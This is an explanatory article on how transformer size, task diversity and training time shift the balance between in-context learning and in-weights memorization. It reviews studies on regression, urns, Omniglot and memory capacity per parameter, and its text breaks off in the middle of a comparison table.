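# How model size affects the balance between in-context learning and memorization

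## Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

In-context learning (ICL) is the use of information in the prompt to solve a task at inference time, without changing the network's weights. For example, a user relies on ICL when they give a language model three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word without one. In in-weights learning (IWL), the network answers using item-to-answer associations stored in its weights during training, and the prompt supplies only the question.

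The contrast between learning from the prompt and learning in the weights became a research topic after 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed that it could learn tasks from examples in its prompt without being trained specifically to do so. A network that has seen many tasks in training can often reach the right answer either by using the examples in its prompt or by recalling an answer stored in its weights. The difference shows on a new task, where stored answers don't help.

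Most of the experiments use small networks and artificial tasks, so the experimenter knows every task in the training data and can calculate what a perfect memorizer would answer. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on web text.

### The transformer in brief

Nearly all of these networks are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks.

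Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and brings over information from those that match. The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately and holds much of the stored knowledge. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of these models, describes how each layer reads from the residual stream, which is the vector at each position, and adds its result back to it. The length of this vector is the embedding width.

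Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of prediction error on the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so the model has to use attention to gather evidence from across the prompt.

### How experimenters tell ICL from IWL

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) set up the contrast with images in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight images with their labels and then a ninth image, whose label the transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In many sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the transformer could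 get the right answer either by copying the label from the prompt or by recalling it from the weights.

To find out which it was doing, the researchers ran two tests:

- For ICL, they showed two characters that had never occurred in training, four drawings of each, and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in every sequence. Only the prompt could reveal the correct label. Guessing succeeds half the time.
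- For IWL, they kept the labels from training but left the query character out of the prompt. Only the weights could supply the answer, and guessing succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts.

When every character was equally common in training, transformers that did well on one test did badly on the other. Chan and colleagues also trained on skewed data, in which a few characters are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural language. But at a moderate skew, a single transformer recalled the labels of the ten most common characters and still learned new characters from the prompt. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the distinction between ICL and IWL is often unclear, since ICL can depend partly on information in the weights and apparent IWL may involve some simple copying from the prompt.

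### The memorizing and the generalizing solution

Many later experiments replace the labelled images with a finite set of tasks. The experimenter draws, say, 64 tasks from a much larger family and builds each training sequence from one of them, without indicating which one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) puts several such experiments into one framework and compares trained transformers with two ideal predictors.

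The memorizing solution stores the training tasks and uses the prompt only to infer which one applies. It averages the stored tasks' predictions, weighting each by how well its task explains the prompt. The generalizing solution estimates the task from the prompt itself, so it also works on tasks never seen in training.

The memorizing and generalizing solutions both follow Bayes' rule, but they differ in the prior, meaning the tasks that count as possible before the prompt begins. The memorizing solution's prior includes only the training tasks, while the generalizing solution's prior includes the whole family of tasks from which the experimenter drew them.

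### Example: two stored coins

Suppose the training data came from only two coins, used equally often. One lands heads with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.2. The prompt shows four tosses, three of them heads.

The memorizing solution starts from the probability that each coin would produce those tosses:

- the 0.9 coin: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729
- the 0.2 coin: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064

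The 0.9 coin accounts for about 92% of the total, so its weight is 0.92 and the other coin's is 0.08. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 0.84.

The generalizing solution has no list of coins. If every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first toss, the add-one rule gives the best prediction, which is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. For three heads in four tosses, that is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67.

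If the tosses did come from the 0.9 coin, the memorizing solution is more accurate for some time. After nine heads in ten tosses, it predicts 0.90, while the add-one rule predicts 0.83. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe the same tradeoff for Markov chains, random sequences where each state depends only on the one before. A network can identify a stored chain from a shorter sequence than it needs to estimate a chain from scratch, but it has to encode every stored chain in its parameters.

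If a new, fair coin gives three heads in four tosses, the two predictions are again 0.84 and 0.67, both too high. More tosses improve only the add-one rule's prediction. After ten heads in twenty tosses, the add-one rule gives 11/22, or 0.5. The memorizing solution gives 0.20, because the fair coin is not on its list and an even split is more probable from the 0.2 coin than from the 0.9 coin. A longer prompt from the fair coin moves this prediction even closer to 0.2.

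Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on a larger version of this problem, with urns in place of coins and up to 16 types of ball. With m types, the add-one rule for type k becomes (n + 1) / (C + m), where n is the number of balls of that type among the C drawn so far. (The paper's appendix prints the denominator as C alone, which would make the probabilities add up to more than one.)

### The same pair in linear regression

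The best-known test of the two solutions is linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), a task is a hidden vector w, usually of eight numbers. Each example in the prompt pairs an input x with a target y, which is w·x plus random noise. The transformer has to predict the target for the next input from up to 16 such examples. The training set contains M hidden vectors, all drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

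The memorizing solution estimates w as a weighted average of the M stored vectors:

estimate of w = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored vector that misses the targets in the prompt by a wide margin gets almost no weight. The generalizing solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

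X contains the inputs in the prompt, y contains the targets, and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't include any training tasks, so ridge regression doesn't need to store them, whereas a memorizer with 16,384 tasks in eight dimensions has to store 131,072 numbers. This difference in storage is the main reason to expect network size to matter.

It is puzzling that a network would ever generalize. The memorizing solution has the lowest loss that any predictor can reach on the training tasks, so training should lead to it.

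Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the generalizing solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one. They analysed kernel regression, which fits combinations of fixed features and, unlike a transformer, cannot learn new ones. As the training data grow, the method fits the memorizing solution in stages, from simple terms to complicated ones. It starts by predicting from the average training task. It then fits the terms up to degree three, which together roughly estimate the task from the prompt, and at this stage it performs well on new tasks. It fits the higher-degree terms only later, and these pull each estimate towards the nearest stored task.

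On this account, a network generalizes because it has not finished fitting the memorizing solution. Turnbull and Simon derive the result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and only conjecture that it extends to other kinds of in-context learning.

### "Memorized" has two meanings

Researchers use the word for two different things, and mixing them up leads to wrong conclusions about what a network has lost.

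In image classification, a network that has memorized its training data matches the query image to a stored item and returns the label stored with it. This is in-weights learning (IWL) in the strict sense because, as Wurgaft and colleagues point out, such a predictor completely ignores the examples in the prompt.

In regression, Markov chains and urns, a network that has memorized stores whole tasks, but it still needs the prompt to identify which one applies. In the coin example, an empty prompt would give a prediction of 0.55, the average of the two coins, and the four tosses move it to 0.84. Because identifying a stored task uses the prompt, it counts as ICL under the definition above. However, the network cannot handle a task that it has not stored.

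A test has to use new tasks to distinguish generalization from memorization, because predictions can improve with more examples in both cases. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) measured this improvement on both training tasks and unseen ones. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with random projections and permuting the labels. Transformers trained on few tasks memorized the answers and gained nothing from further examples in the prompt. With more training tasks, accuracy rose as the prompt included more examples, but only on tasks from the training set. With 8,192 or more training tasks, sufficiently large transformers also improved on unseen tasks, even those made from pictures of clothing.

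### Task diversity and the threshold

Task diversity is the number of distinct tasks in the training data. It differs from the amount of data, because an experimenter can generate any number of sequences from the same few tasks.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of sequences per task independently. Their base transformer had eight blocks and an embedding width of 128. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the memorizing solution, near-perfect on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The researchers then held the number of tasks fixed and supplied more sequences per task, by using larger batches or training for longer. Up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, this generally pushed the transformer towards memorizing. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks onwards, it brought the transformer closer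 to ridge regression, even though the memorizing solution would still have given a lower training loss.

The point of reversal is called the task-diversity threshold, and it depends on both the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32. A small transformer with four blocks and an embedding width of 64 had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, about an eighth of the base transformer's. Training the small transformer four times as long did not change its threshold.

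*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a simplified network, reproduces the split. The network's loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls steadily when there are 100.

Researchers disagree about whether the threshold is permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close their regression transformers were to each of the two solutions. In runs that seemed well past the threshold, the transformers kept approaching ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues had reported, but they approached the memorizing solution faster. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation and expect that long enough training would end in memorization. The earlier comparison missed the movement toward memorization because it measured only the distance from ridge regression. However, the runs by Wurgaft and colleagues stopped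 at 100,000 steps without showing a reversal to memorization.

The number of tasks may also be the wrong measure. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-block transformers on sets of exactly 256 regression tasks. Transformers trained on an ordinary random set first generalized and later memorized. When they adjusted the tasks so that the set matched the fourth-order statistics of a Gaussian distribution, the transformer kept generalizing throughout training. A partial adjustment delayed memorization. In their view, the relevant measure is how Gaussian the set of tasks is. A larger random sample from a Gaussian usually looks more Gaussian, which would explain why the number of tasks works as well as it does.

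Other papers define diversity by coverage:

- *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) draws the training tasks from a cap on the surface of a sphere. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, transformers could also solve tasks from the opposite side, whatever the number of dimensions.
- *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers count individual tasks and others count classes of functions. It proposes counting the separate directions that the training tasks span.

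Two experiments with equal "task diversity" may therefore have quite different training data.

### Transience

ICL is transient when it appears and later disappears during one training run while the training loss keeps falling. Singh and colleagues showed this in image classification, where transformers that had learned to use labels from the prompt went back to using labels stored in their weights.

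"Memorized" again has two meanings, because the network stops using the prompt in the image experiments, but in regression it keeps using it and loses only the ability to solve new tasks.

### What "size" refers to

Capacity is how much a network can store or represent in its parameters. A larger network has more of it, but researchers enlarge networks in several ways, and the results need not agree. At least five quantities go by the name of size:

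- Total parameters: all the adjustable weights in the network. Each of the next three quantities adds to this number.
- Depth: the number of blocks in the stack. More depth allows more steps of computation between prompt and answer.
- Embedding width: the length of the residual stream. A larger value gives the layers more room to pass information to each other, and it also enlarges the weight matrices in every attention and feed-forward layer.
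- Feed-forward width: the number of hidden units inside each feed-forward layer. An experimenter can change it and leave the residual stream alone. Wurgaft and colleagues did so, with feed-forward widths of 32, 256 and 512 and an embedding width of 64 throughout.
- State: the working memory through which earlier parts of a sequence can influence the next prediction. In a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, it is the vector carried from step to step. In a transformer it grows with the size of the attention keys, the number of layers and the length of the sequence, according to Kirsch and colleagues, who found it a better guide to learning from the prompt than parameter count.

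The size of a transformer's state and its capacity to store knowledge can change independently. A longer prompt enlarges the state without changing the knowledge stored in the weights, and wider feed-forward layers add room for knowledge without enlarging the state.

Many comparisons change several of these five quantities at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones shift the balance between the generalizing and the memorizing solution, and in which direction. For example, the base transformer of Raventós and colleagues has twice the depth and twice the embedding width of their small one, so the eightfold gap between the two thresholds is not enough to tell which difference produced it.

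## The view that more parameters favour memorization

Only the memorizing solution has to store the training tasks, so extra parameters should help it most. On this view, a large network switches to memorization sooner than a small one trained on the same data, and it still does so when there are more tasks to store.

Wurgaft and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument. Their formula weighs the memorizing solution's lower loss against its greater complexity, and they find that complexity matters less as the feed-forward layers get wider. The argument builds on the simpler idea that a network's storage is limited and grows with its size. That idea comes from experiments that measured how many bits a network can hold.

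### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure how much a network can memorize by training it on random data. Such data contain no pattern to learn, so the network can answer correctly only from memory.

Theorists had already shown that a perceptron, a network with a single layer, can store at least two bits per parameter. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for a similar figure in recurrent networks. They generated random strings of zeros and ones, gave each string a random label of 0 or 1, and trained the networks to return the labels. If a network labels a fraction p of b strings correctly, the information it has stored, in bits, is:

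b × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

For 1,000 strings, perfect recall counts as 1,000 bits, 90% accuracy as about 531, and guessing as zero. Collins and colleagues searched for the number of strings and the training settings that gave the highest total. This total grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at roughly five bits per parameter. They measured the state separately and found that it could hold about one real number per hidden unit.

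Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, extended the question to transformers and to data closer to real knowledge. They invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because they chose these details at random, they could calculate that each person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They then used the transformer's prediction error on the names and details alone to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

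After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best transformers stored two bits per parameter or slightly more, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. After only 100 exposures, the figure was about one bit per parameter, so capacity in practice depends on training as well as size.

Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the feed-forward layers. After 1,000 exposures, the remaining parameters still held about two bits each, so attention layers can store facts too. After 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut the bits per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

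In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style transformers only on random sequences of 64 tokens (units of text), drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They used larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, and took that plateau as the capacity. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The researchers call their figures a lower bound, since training may not find the weights that store the most.

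Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from what the experimenters counted. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the transformer's memory of the biographies' wording, while Morris and colleagues counted every token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses factual knowledge to estimate language models' undisclosed sizes.

### Where the parameters are matters

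Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether storage grows in proportion to every kind of parameter. They trained transformers on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and looked for the smallest embedding width that allowed perfect recall. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and showed the transformers each fact up to 40,000 times.

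For a one-layer transformer, the width needed for N facts closely followed this curve:

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

At 49,920 facts, this comes to a width of about 20. The attention and feed-forward layers then had only 4,617 parameters in total, far fewer than one per fact. But every subject and object had its own vector in the embedding table, which held 99% of the model's parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li. Their result shows that a transformer may need few parameters in its layers if it has a separate vector for each item, but storing the facts still takes parameters.

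Adding layers helped less than adding width. With the embedding width fixed at 8, the number of facts a transformer could store grew more slowly than the number of layers. In one of the two curves that fitted the data, doubling the layers raised the number of facts by about 57%. The deeper transformers had the same training budget as the shallow ones and used more of it, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

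### From storage to memorization

Morris and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that limited storage pushes a network to generalize. They trained transformers on different amounts of real text. When the text fitted within a transformer's capacity, the model memorized it and did poorly on new text. Once the text exceeded that capacity, performance on new text began to improve. One explanation they give is that a transformer without room for every example has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. A larger transformer would need more text before it began to generalize.

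The two task-diversity thresholds reported by Raventós and colleagues differ by a factor of eight, which fits this pattern. If the feed-forward layers were four times as wide as the embedding, as is usual, each block has about 12 × (embedding width)² parameters. The base transformer then has about 1.57 million parameters and the small one about 197,000, which is also a factor of eight. A storage limit would produce a threshold proportional to the parameter count, though two transformers are too few to establish a rule.

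However, the base transformer had probably not run out of storage at its threshold. At two bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.1 million bits, or 24 bits for each of the 131,072 numbers in 16,384 tasks. That is ample, even allowing for the parameters that have to compare the stored tasks with the prompt. Storage does run out in some cases, as Gibson and colleagues found with Markov chains, but a network can also generalize before it runs out.

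Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, show this in a different kind of task. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number and held out half of the possible problems for testing. Generalizing here meant answering the held-out problems rather than learning in context, since the prompt contained no worked examples.

Some small transformers generalized at once, although their estimated capacity exceeded the information in the training answers. Larger ones memorized the training answers first and solved new problems only later, a delay researchers call grokking.

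Song and Ye also timed how quickly the transformers could memorize random answers. The time depended mainly on f, the share of the transformer's capacity that the answers would fill:

epochs needed ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.1 × f)

Doubling a transformer's parameters, so that the answers filled 20% of its capacity instead of 40%, cut the time it took to memorize them from about 1,030 epochs (passes through the training data) to 111. Larger transformers therefore memorized faster even when the smaller ones had enough capacity.

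The view therefore has to include more than a storage limit to explain why a network that could store all its tasks learns the generalizing solution first, and why a larger network switches to memorization sooner.

### Three settings and one measure

Wurgaft and colleagues worked with three settings:

- Balls and urns: each urn has its own mix of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, and the transformer predicts the next draw.
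- Linear regression: the hidden vectors have 8, 12 or 16 numbers.
- Classification: each task is an item, represented by a vector, with a label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows noisy copies of many items with their labels and then another noisy copy of one of them, whose label the transformer has to predict.

In classification, the memorizing solution compares the last item with its stored list, and the generalizing solution compares it with the items in the prompt.

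The researchers varied the number of tasks from 4 to 4,096 and usually trained for 100,000 steps. At many points in training they measured the distance between the transformer's predictions and those of each solution. They then combined the distances into a single number, the relative distance:

r = (distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing) / (distance between the two solutions)

relative distance = (r + 1) / 2

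A relative distance of 0 means the transformer predicts like the generalizing solution, and 1 means it predicts like the memorizing solution. For example, if the two solutions are 4 units apart and the transformer is 3 units from the generalizing solution and 1 unit from the memorizing one, r is 0.5 and the relative distance is 0.75.

This measure makes sense only if the transformer lies roughly between the two solutions. Early in training it resembles neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply their formula only after that phase.

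For each combination of settings, they drew a map with training steps on one axis and the number of tasks on the other. The maps look much alike. The transformer memorizes almost from the start when there are few tasks, and stays close to the generalizing solution for the whole run when there are many. With an intermediate number of tasks, it first generalizes and then memorizes, a pattern called transience.

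### The formula

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a contest between two hypotheses, the memorizing solution M and the generalizing solution G. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training as the product of two ratios: how much better M explains the training data, and how much more plausible M was at the outset. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With two assumptions about neural networks, this becomes:

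log-odds of M = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where ΔK = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The quantities are:

- N: the number of training steps.
- ΔL, the loss gap: how much lower the average loss of the memorizing solution is on the training tasks.
- K_M and K_G: the complexities of the two solutions in bits, meaning the length of the shortest program that would carry out each one.
- ΔK, the complexity gap: the extra complexity of the memorizing solution after applying the exponent β.
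- α, β and γ: three numbers that the researchers fit to the transformer's behaviour.

The first part is the loss term. Loss is a negative log-probability, so each training sequence adds ΔL to the log-odds on average, and an ideal learner would add N × ΔL after N sequences. Neural networks learn less efficiently. Their loss usually falls as a power law, with large gains early and smaller ones later. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the gain at step n is proportional to n^(−α). The total gain over N steps is then proportional to N^(1−α), and γ sets the scale.

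The complexity term comes from the assumption that neural networks favour simple solutions. In algorithmic information theory, a solution whose shortest program is K bits long has a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K), and each extra bit halves that probability. A long program may still be easy for a transformer to carry out, so the researchers raise K to the power β. A lower β weakens the penalty on complexity.

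The log-odds then set the mix of the two predictions:

prediction = s × (prediction of M) + (1 − s) × (prediction of G), with s = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the transformer predicts like the simpler, generalizing solution. As training continues, the loss term grows while the complexity term stays the same. If the memorizing solution has any advantage in loss, the loss term eventually exceeds the complexity term.

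### Time to transience

The switch from generalizing to memorizing happens when the two terms are equal and the log-odds are zero:

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL = ΔK

Dividing by γ × ΔL gives

N^(1−α) = ΔK / (γ × ΔL)

and raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives the time to transience, N*:

N* = [ΔK / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Greater task diversity makes the stored list longer, which raises ΔK, and brings the two solutions' predictions closer together, which lowers ΔL. With α between 0 and 1, the outer exponent is greater than 1 and magnifies both effects, so the time to transience grows faster than the number of tasks. As the loss gap ΔL approaches zero, N* grows without limit, and generalization could last as long as training continues.

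Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with urns, using a learning rate that declined during training. They trained transformers for 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million on 512. The time to transience did grow faster than the number of urns, but at the two highest diversities the transformers moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula predicted.

### Illustrative example: a lower complexity penalty

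The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the memorizing solution has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the generalizing solution 1,000 bits. Let α be 0.5, so that the outer exponent is 2, and let γ × ΔL be 5.

With β = 0.8:

- 10,000^0.8 is about 1,585 and 1,000^0.8 is about 251, a difference of 1,334.
- Multiplying by ln 2 gives a complexity gap of about 924.
- The time to transience is (924 / 5)², or about 34,000 steps.

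With β = 0.7:

- 10,000^0.7 is about 631 and 1,000^0.7 is about 126, a difference of 505.
- Multiplying by ln 2 gives a complexity gap of about 350.
- The time to transience is (350 / 5)², or about 4,900 steps.

Lowering β from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore shortens the time to transience about sevenfold, even with the same tasks and loss gap. At 20,000 steps, the network with β = 0.8 would still be generalizing, while the other would be memorizing. If larger networks have a lower β, they could switch from generalizing to memorizing much earlier than small ones.

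### The fit and the effect of feed-forward width

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. For each map, they adjusted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the points and keeping the rest for checking. The formula then reproduced the transformers' predictions closely:

| Setting | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation with relative distance |
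|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

The last column is more impressive because the researchers fitted the formula to the transformers' predictions, not to the relative distance. All three numbers are necessary. Without β, the penalty on complexity was far too strong, and without α, the formula predicted that the transformers would memorize much faster than they did.

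Wurgaft and colleagues varied network size only by changing the feed-forward width, testing three values from 32 to 512. Wider transformers memorized in conditions where narrower ones still generalized, which moved the boundary on the map towards memorization. The fitted β fell exponentially with width. The researchers suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less and so memorize more.

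This comparison is cleaner than most because only the feed-forward layer changed size. In the urn experiments, which used a single transformer block, the attention layer had about 16,000 parameters. The feed-forward layer grew from about 4,000 parameters to 66,000, which made the whole block about four times as large.

### Weak points in the argument

The direction of the width effect doesn't depend on the formula, since the measured boundary moved too. The explanation through β is less secure because the formula has no term for network size. The researchers refit β for each width and then observe that it has fallen, so nobody could have used the formula to predict the shift for a new width. They report an exponential trend, but they fit it to only three widths, which is a weak test of any curve.

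Nothing connects β to the number of bits a parameter can store, either. Song and Ye come closer to a prediction from size, since their equation calculates memorization time from the share of capacity in use. But they fitted it to random answers, and it doesn't cover the choice between two ways of using a prompt.

A change in learning speed could have a similar effect. In the example above, leaving β at 0.8 and making γ about 2.6 times as large would shorten the time to transience by the same factor of seven. The larger network would then learn more from each step, without a weaker preference for simplicity. The two explanations differ across task diversities, because a change in γ shortens every time to transience by the same factor, whereas a change in β matters most where there are many tasks to store. The fits cover 11 diversities, so they can in principle separate the two explanations,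 but they cover only three widths.

The complexity estimates are also rough. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a program for each solution, added the table of stored tasks if the solution needed one, and compressed the files with four standard tools, taking the smallest result as the complexity. The compressed size shows how compactly a computer can store a solution, which may differ from how hard the solution is for a transformer to learn.

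The difference mattered in classification, where the compressed files for the two solutions were almost the same size in three conditions with 16-dimensional items and few tasks, yet the transformers clearly tended to memorize. Copying a label from the prompt was apparently harder for them than remembering a few items. The researchers multiplied the code size of the generalizing solution by five in these conditions, which improved the fit, and they describe this as a limitation. The complexity term therefore had to be corrected by hand when the generalizing solution was harder to learn.

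Such cases also count against a simple link between size and memorization. If using the prompt is difficult, a larger network might be better at that too. The digit classifiers of Kirsch and colleagues, for instance, generalized to unseen tasks only when they were large enough.

The formula also overstates how completely the transformers memorize. It predicts that they will reach the memorizing solution with enough training, but with a constant learning rate, many levelled off before getting there. A declining learning rate brought some runs closer to the predicted path, though the effect disappeared in longer runs and, in regression, after a small change to the start of the schedule.

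Finally, all of these transformers were tiny, and only their feed-forward layers grew. When Singh and colleagues enlarged the embedding width instead, in-context learning lasted longer.

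## The view that wider models keep in-context learning longer

All the layers of a transformer write to the same residual stream. If in-context learning and in-weights learning compete for space in that stream, widening it should let in-context learning last longer. The main evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who found this effect when they increased the embedding width, which also widens the residual stream. Wurgaft and colleagues found the opposite when they widened only the feed-forward layers.

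### Training past the peak

In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues used the handwritten characters and the two tests from Chan and colleagues, but designed every training sequence so that either copying or recall would work. Each prompt showed the query character three times and a second character three times, so that the transformer couldn't succeed by picking the most frequent label.

The standard transformer had 12 layers, an embedding width of 64 and eight attention heads per layer. Most runs lasted 50 million steps, with 32 sequences per step, and the researchers ran every experiment with two random seeds. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak.

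In the longer runs, accuracy on the ICL test peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on the IWL test rose very slowly. A full run contained 1.6 billion of the more than 10²⁷ possible sequences, so the transformer couldn't have memorized whole sequences. But there were only about 32,000 different drawings, and each was the query about 50,000 times, so the transformer had ample opportunity to store their labels.

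Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some training prompts contained no image that matched the query. On those prompts, a network has to store labels to lower its loss. Singh and colleagues removed this need by including a match in every prompt, and in-context learning still faded.

### Depth and embedding width

Making the transformer deeper had no consistent effect on ICL. A model with 18 layers reached a lower peak on the ICL test than one with 12, and ICL declined at a similar rate at every depth. Models with a larger embedding width reached higher peaks, and their ICL declined more slowly.

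Total parameter count doesn't explain this difference, since extra layers add parameters too. However, a larger embedding width also enlarges the attention and feed-forward layers, so the comparison can't show that the residual stream itself made ICL last longer.

### The argument from competition for room

Singh and colleagues looked at the residual stream because ICL and IWL might interfere with each other there. In the standard transformer, the vector at each position has only 64 numbers to represent what the image looks like, what the prompt reveals about it and what the weights have stored about it. If ICL and IWL use overlapping directions in this vector, strengthening one can disturb the other. A longer vector has more directions, so the two should interfere less.

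Wider models might also simply be better at ICL, with or without competition. To check this, the researchers trained models of different widths on data that allowed only one strategy:

- In the ICL-only data, the labels 0 and 1 changed at random from sequence to sequence, so there was nothing to store.
- In the IWL-only data, the query character never appeared in the prompt, so there was nothing to copy.

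Greater width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning (ICL), so Singh and colleagues concluded that ICL lasted longer in wider models because it faced less competition.

In-context learning (ICL) lasted longer in wider models even though in-weights learning (IWL) had also improved. This strengthens the case for this view, because if greater width only made labels easier to store, one would expect IWL to displace ICL sooner.

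### Penalizing different parts of the network

The researchers also tried L2 regularization, which discourages large weights by adding the squared weights to the loss. With a suitable penalty, ICL no longer declined during the training period, and IWL faded slightly instead. This suggests that ICL needs smaller weights than IWL. With penalties above 0.0001, ICL became transient again and IWL never developed.

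Singh and colleagues then penalized one part of the network at a time. A penalty on the attention layers alone didn't prevent ICL from fading, but a penalty on the feed-forward layers or the image encoder made it fade less. Since feed-forward layers store much of the network's knowledge, they took this as further evidence that IWL displaces ICL.

The benefit to in-context learning (ICL) from penalizing the feed-forward weights is good evidence that ICL competes with in-weights learning (IWL), but it doesn't show what they compete for. The penalty makes IWL harder to learn without adding capacity to the residual stream. ICL could benefit in the same way if the two strategies competed for attention heads, or if whichever strategy was learned faster left less error for the other to correct.

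### Other data, including word vectors

Several changes to the data delayed the decline in ICL without preventing it. With more characters, ICL reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. More drawings per character initially raised the peak too, but made the decline steeper. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, and the one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings per character preserved ICL better than the one with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings per character. Each character appears less often when there are more of them, so the model may learn its label more slowly.

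Moderately skewed data postponed both the peak and the decline. With a very strong skew, ICL never appeared.

To get closer to language, the researchers replaced the images with the vectors that LLaMA, a family of language models, assigns to individual tokens. They grouped similar vectors into 3,200 classes of five tokens each and gave every class a label. One class, for example, contained tokens for Britain, England, Madrid and Spanish. They built eight such datasets, two from each of four LLaMA sizes.

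ICL was transient on all eight datasets. It peaked lower and faded sooner than with images, as expected with half as many items per dataset. With some starting weights, it didn't emerge at all. The experiment shows that transience isn't limited to images, but it didn't test ICL in LLaMA itself. The researchers used only LLaMA's token vectors and trained their own small transformers on the same labelling task.

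### The strategy that replaces ICL

Accuracy on the IWL test remained low even after ICL had faded, so it was unclear how the transformer was solving its training task. Singh and colleagues found a clue in an extra test, where accuracy improved when they put the correct label somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, followed this up with a much simpler transformer that had two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and an embedding width of 64. Each prompt contained only two labelled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 characters. In-context learning still appeared and then faded in this model.

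They found that a hybrid strategy, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning, replaced in-context learning. The transformer stores each character's label in its weights, but it can give that label only if the label appears in the prompt. It no longer needs the matching image in the prompt.

An example shows how the researchers distinguished the strategies. Suppose character A always had the label 7 in training, character B always had 12, and the query is a drawing of A.

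| Test | Prompt | Answer from ICL | Answer from the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | a guess |
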